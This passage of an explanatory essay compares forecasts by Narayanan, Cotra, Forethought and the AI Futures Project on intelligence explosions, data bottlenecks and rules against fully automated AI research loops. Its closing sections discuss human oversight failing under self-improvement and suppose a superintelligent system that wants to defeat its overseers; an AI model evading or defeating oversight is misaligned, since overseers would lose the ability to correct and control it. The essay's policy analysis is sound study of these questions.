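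They disagreed about how much warning there would be. Narayanan expects progress to be continuous, partly because he thinks people can make it so by measuring the right things and letting society build defenses against weaker systems first. He compared demands for burdensome precautions without a measurable warning sign to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. The COVID-19 comparison is a good reason not to demand certainty before acting, but it is less useful for deciding which precautions are worth taking.

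The conversation also raised a problem for Narayanan's expectation that people will stay in charge of their work. Cotra described companies whose human chief executives let AI make every decision because their competitors do the same. Narayanan agreed that business was heading that way, but compared the trend to companies' dependence on the internet and thought it premature to plan for firms that AI runs completely. He was much firmer in the 2026 keynote, saying that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI was aligned (had the goals its developers intended), and that society should use policy to prevent it. His forecast that people will remain in control is therefore partly a political goal, and it could prove wrong if governments don't adopt that goal.

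### Forethought on learning from less data

The research organization Forethought has since made a much more detailed case for Cotra's suggestion about learning from fewer examples. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the economy, but expects automated researchers to invent better methods first.

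The argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the procedure that trains it. A model trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning procedure mastered both games. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people now use it for string theory. Forethought therefore thinks a learning procedure invented inside a data center would probably work on real jobs too, especially if its developers could test it on a few of them while developing it.

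If AI learned as efficiently as people do, collecting the data might not take long. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation within four months. Companies might refuse to share what makes them special, but an AI developer could pay them well or train a separate system for each company's use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

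It also considers whether shortages of data could stop the explosion itself, and identifies two that would slow it:

1. Developers now improve their data largely by extracting what human experts know. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.
2. Models understand today's methods well because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, nobody will have written about it, so the models may be worse at using it.

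Forethought argues that each of these problems makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose the first three steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The process is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long.

However, Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and a shortage of computing power could prevent acceleration completely. Some improvements to AI work only in larger training runs, and progress might be half as fast without those improvements. That would halve r, the returns to research effort, lowering the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.6 to 0.95. With r below 1, progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

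Forethought's argument is the most direct challenge to Narayanan's view that AI must learn inside real organizations over many years. If an AI system could learn a job as quickly as a new employee does, it would acquire within months much of the knowledge that he expects to remain with people. But nobody has yet built such a system. Forethought is unsure how much more efficiently language models now learn from data than they used to, and the models in Epoch AI's board-game experiment didn't improve with practice.

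The argument also addresses only some of the external limits. Faster learning wouldn't shorten a clinical trial or give an AI system permission to practice medicine. Forethought limits its one-year estimate to competitive industries, where a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Hospitals, courts and schools often don't face that pressure, so Narayanan's case is much stronger for them than for industries such as software or advertising.

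### Rules for a closed research loop

Narayanan doubts that self-improvement would lead quickly to superintelligence, but in his September 2026 note, published under the name aisnakeoil, he wrote that a research process with no people in it is an important thing to regulate. His reason has to do with control rather than jobs. He thinks more capable AI need not be bad for safety if people can still step in at enough points and invest in understanding what the AI is doing, but that these safeguards could fail under full self-improvement.

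He thinks rules aimed at the closed loop would be more important and more practical than rules based on superintelligence, harm or compute thresholds. A compute threshold applies to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing. Forethought's account of software progress suggests one reason to agree with him about these thresholds. If better methods produce the same abilities with less computing, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. A rule about how a company does its research wouldn't have that problem.

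A rule against closed loops would have other problems. Regulators would need to define a closed loop, which would be hard because companies are unlikely to remove the last person on a particular day. If the rule merely required human approval, a company could easily satisfy it by having someone approve everything, and people at Anthropic already review very little of what its agents do. Narayanan doesn't say how many points of human oversight would be enough, or what the people there must understand. Regulators would also need access to the companies' internal research.

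He and Cotra agreed on that last point in 2025. She wanted companies to disclose how much they rely on AI internally, and he strongly supported the idea as a much lighter measure than restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Such disclosures would help whichever of them is right, by giving early warning of rapid progress or showing that it wasn't happening.

Narayanan also agrees on some points with the companies that are trying to automate research. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that developers "should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." OpenAI warned that people could otherwise lose practical control of research they no longer understood, and said the decision should depend on informed democratic choices. But OpenAI would still allow fully autonomous self-improvement once someone judged it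 safe, and didn't specify who would make that judgment in the statement Narayanan quoted.

The AI Futures Project agrees that human control is valuable while AI is close to the human level, because it gives people more time, but disagrees with Narayanan about what happens later. It compares his safeguards to ordinary computer security, which works against common criminals but not against a determined intelligence agency. It argues that developers must make sure a superintelligent system doesn't want to defeat its overseers. Narayanan would rather stop development before everything depends on that. Both positions give a government reason to find out when a company is about to remove people from its research, though they imply very different views of how soon that will be.
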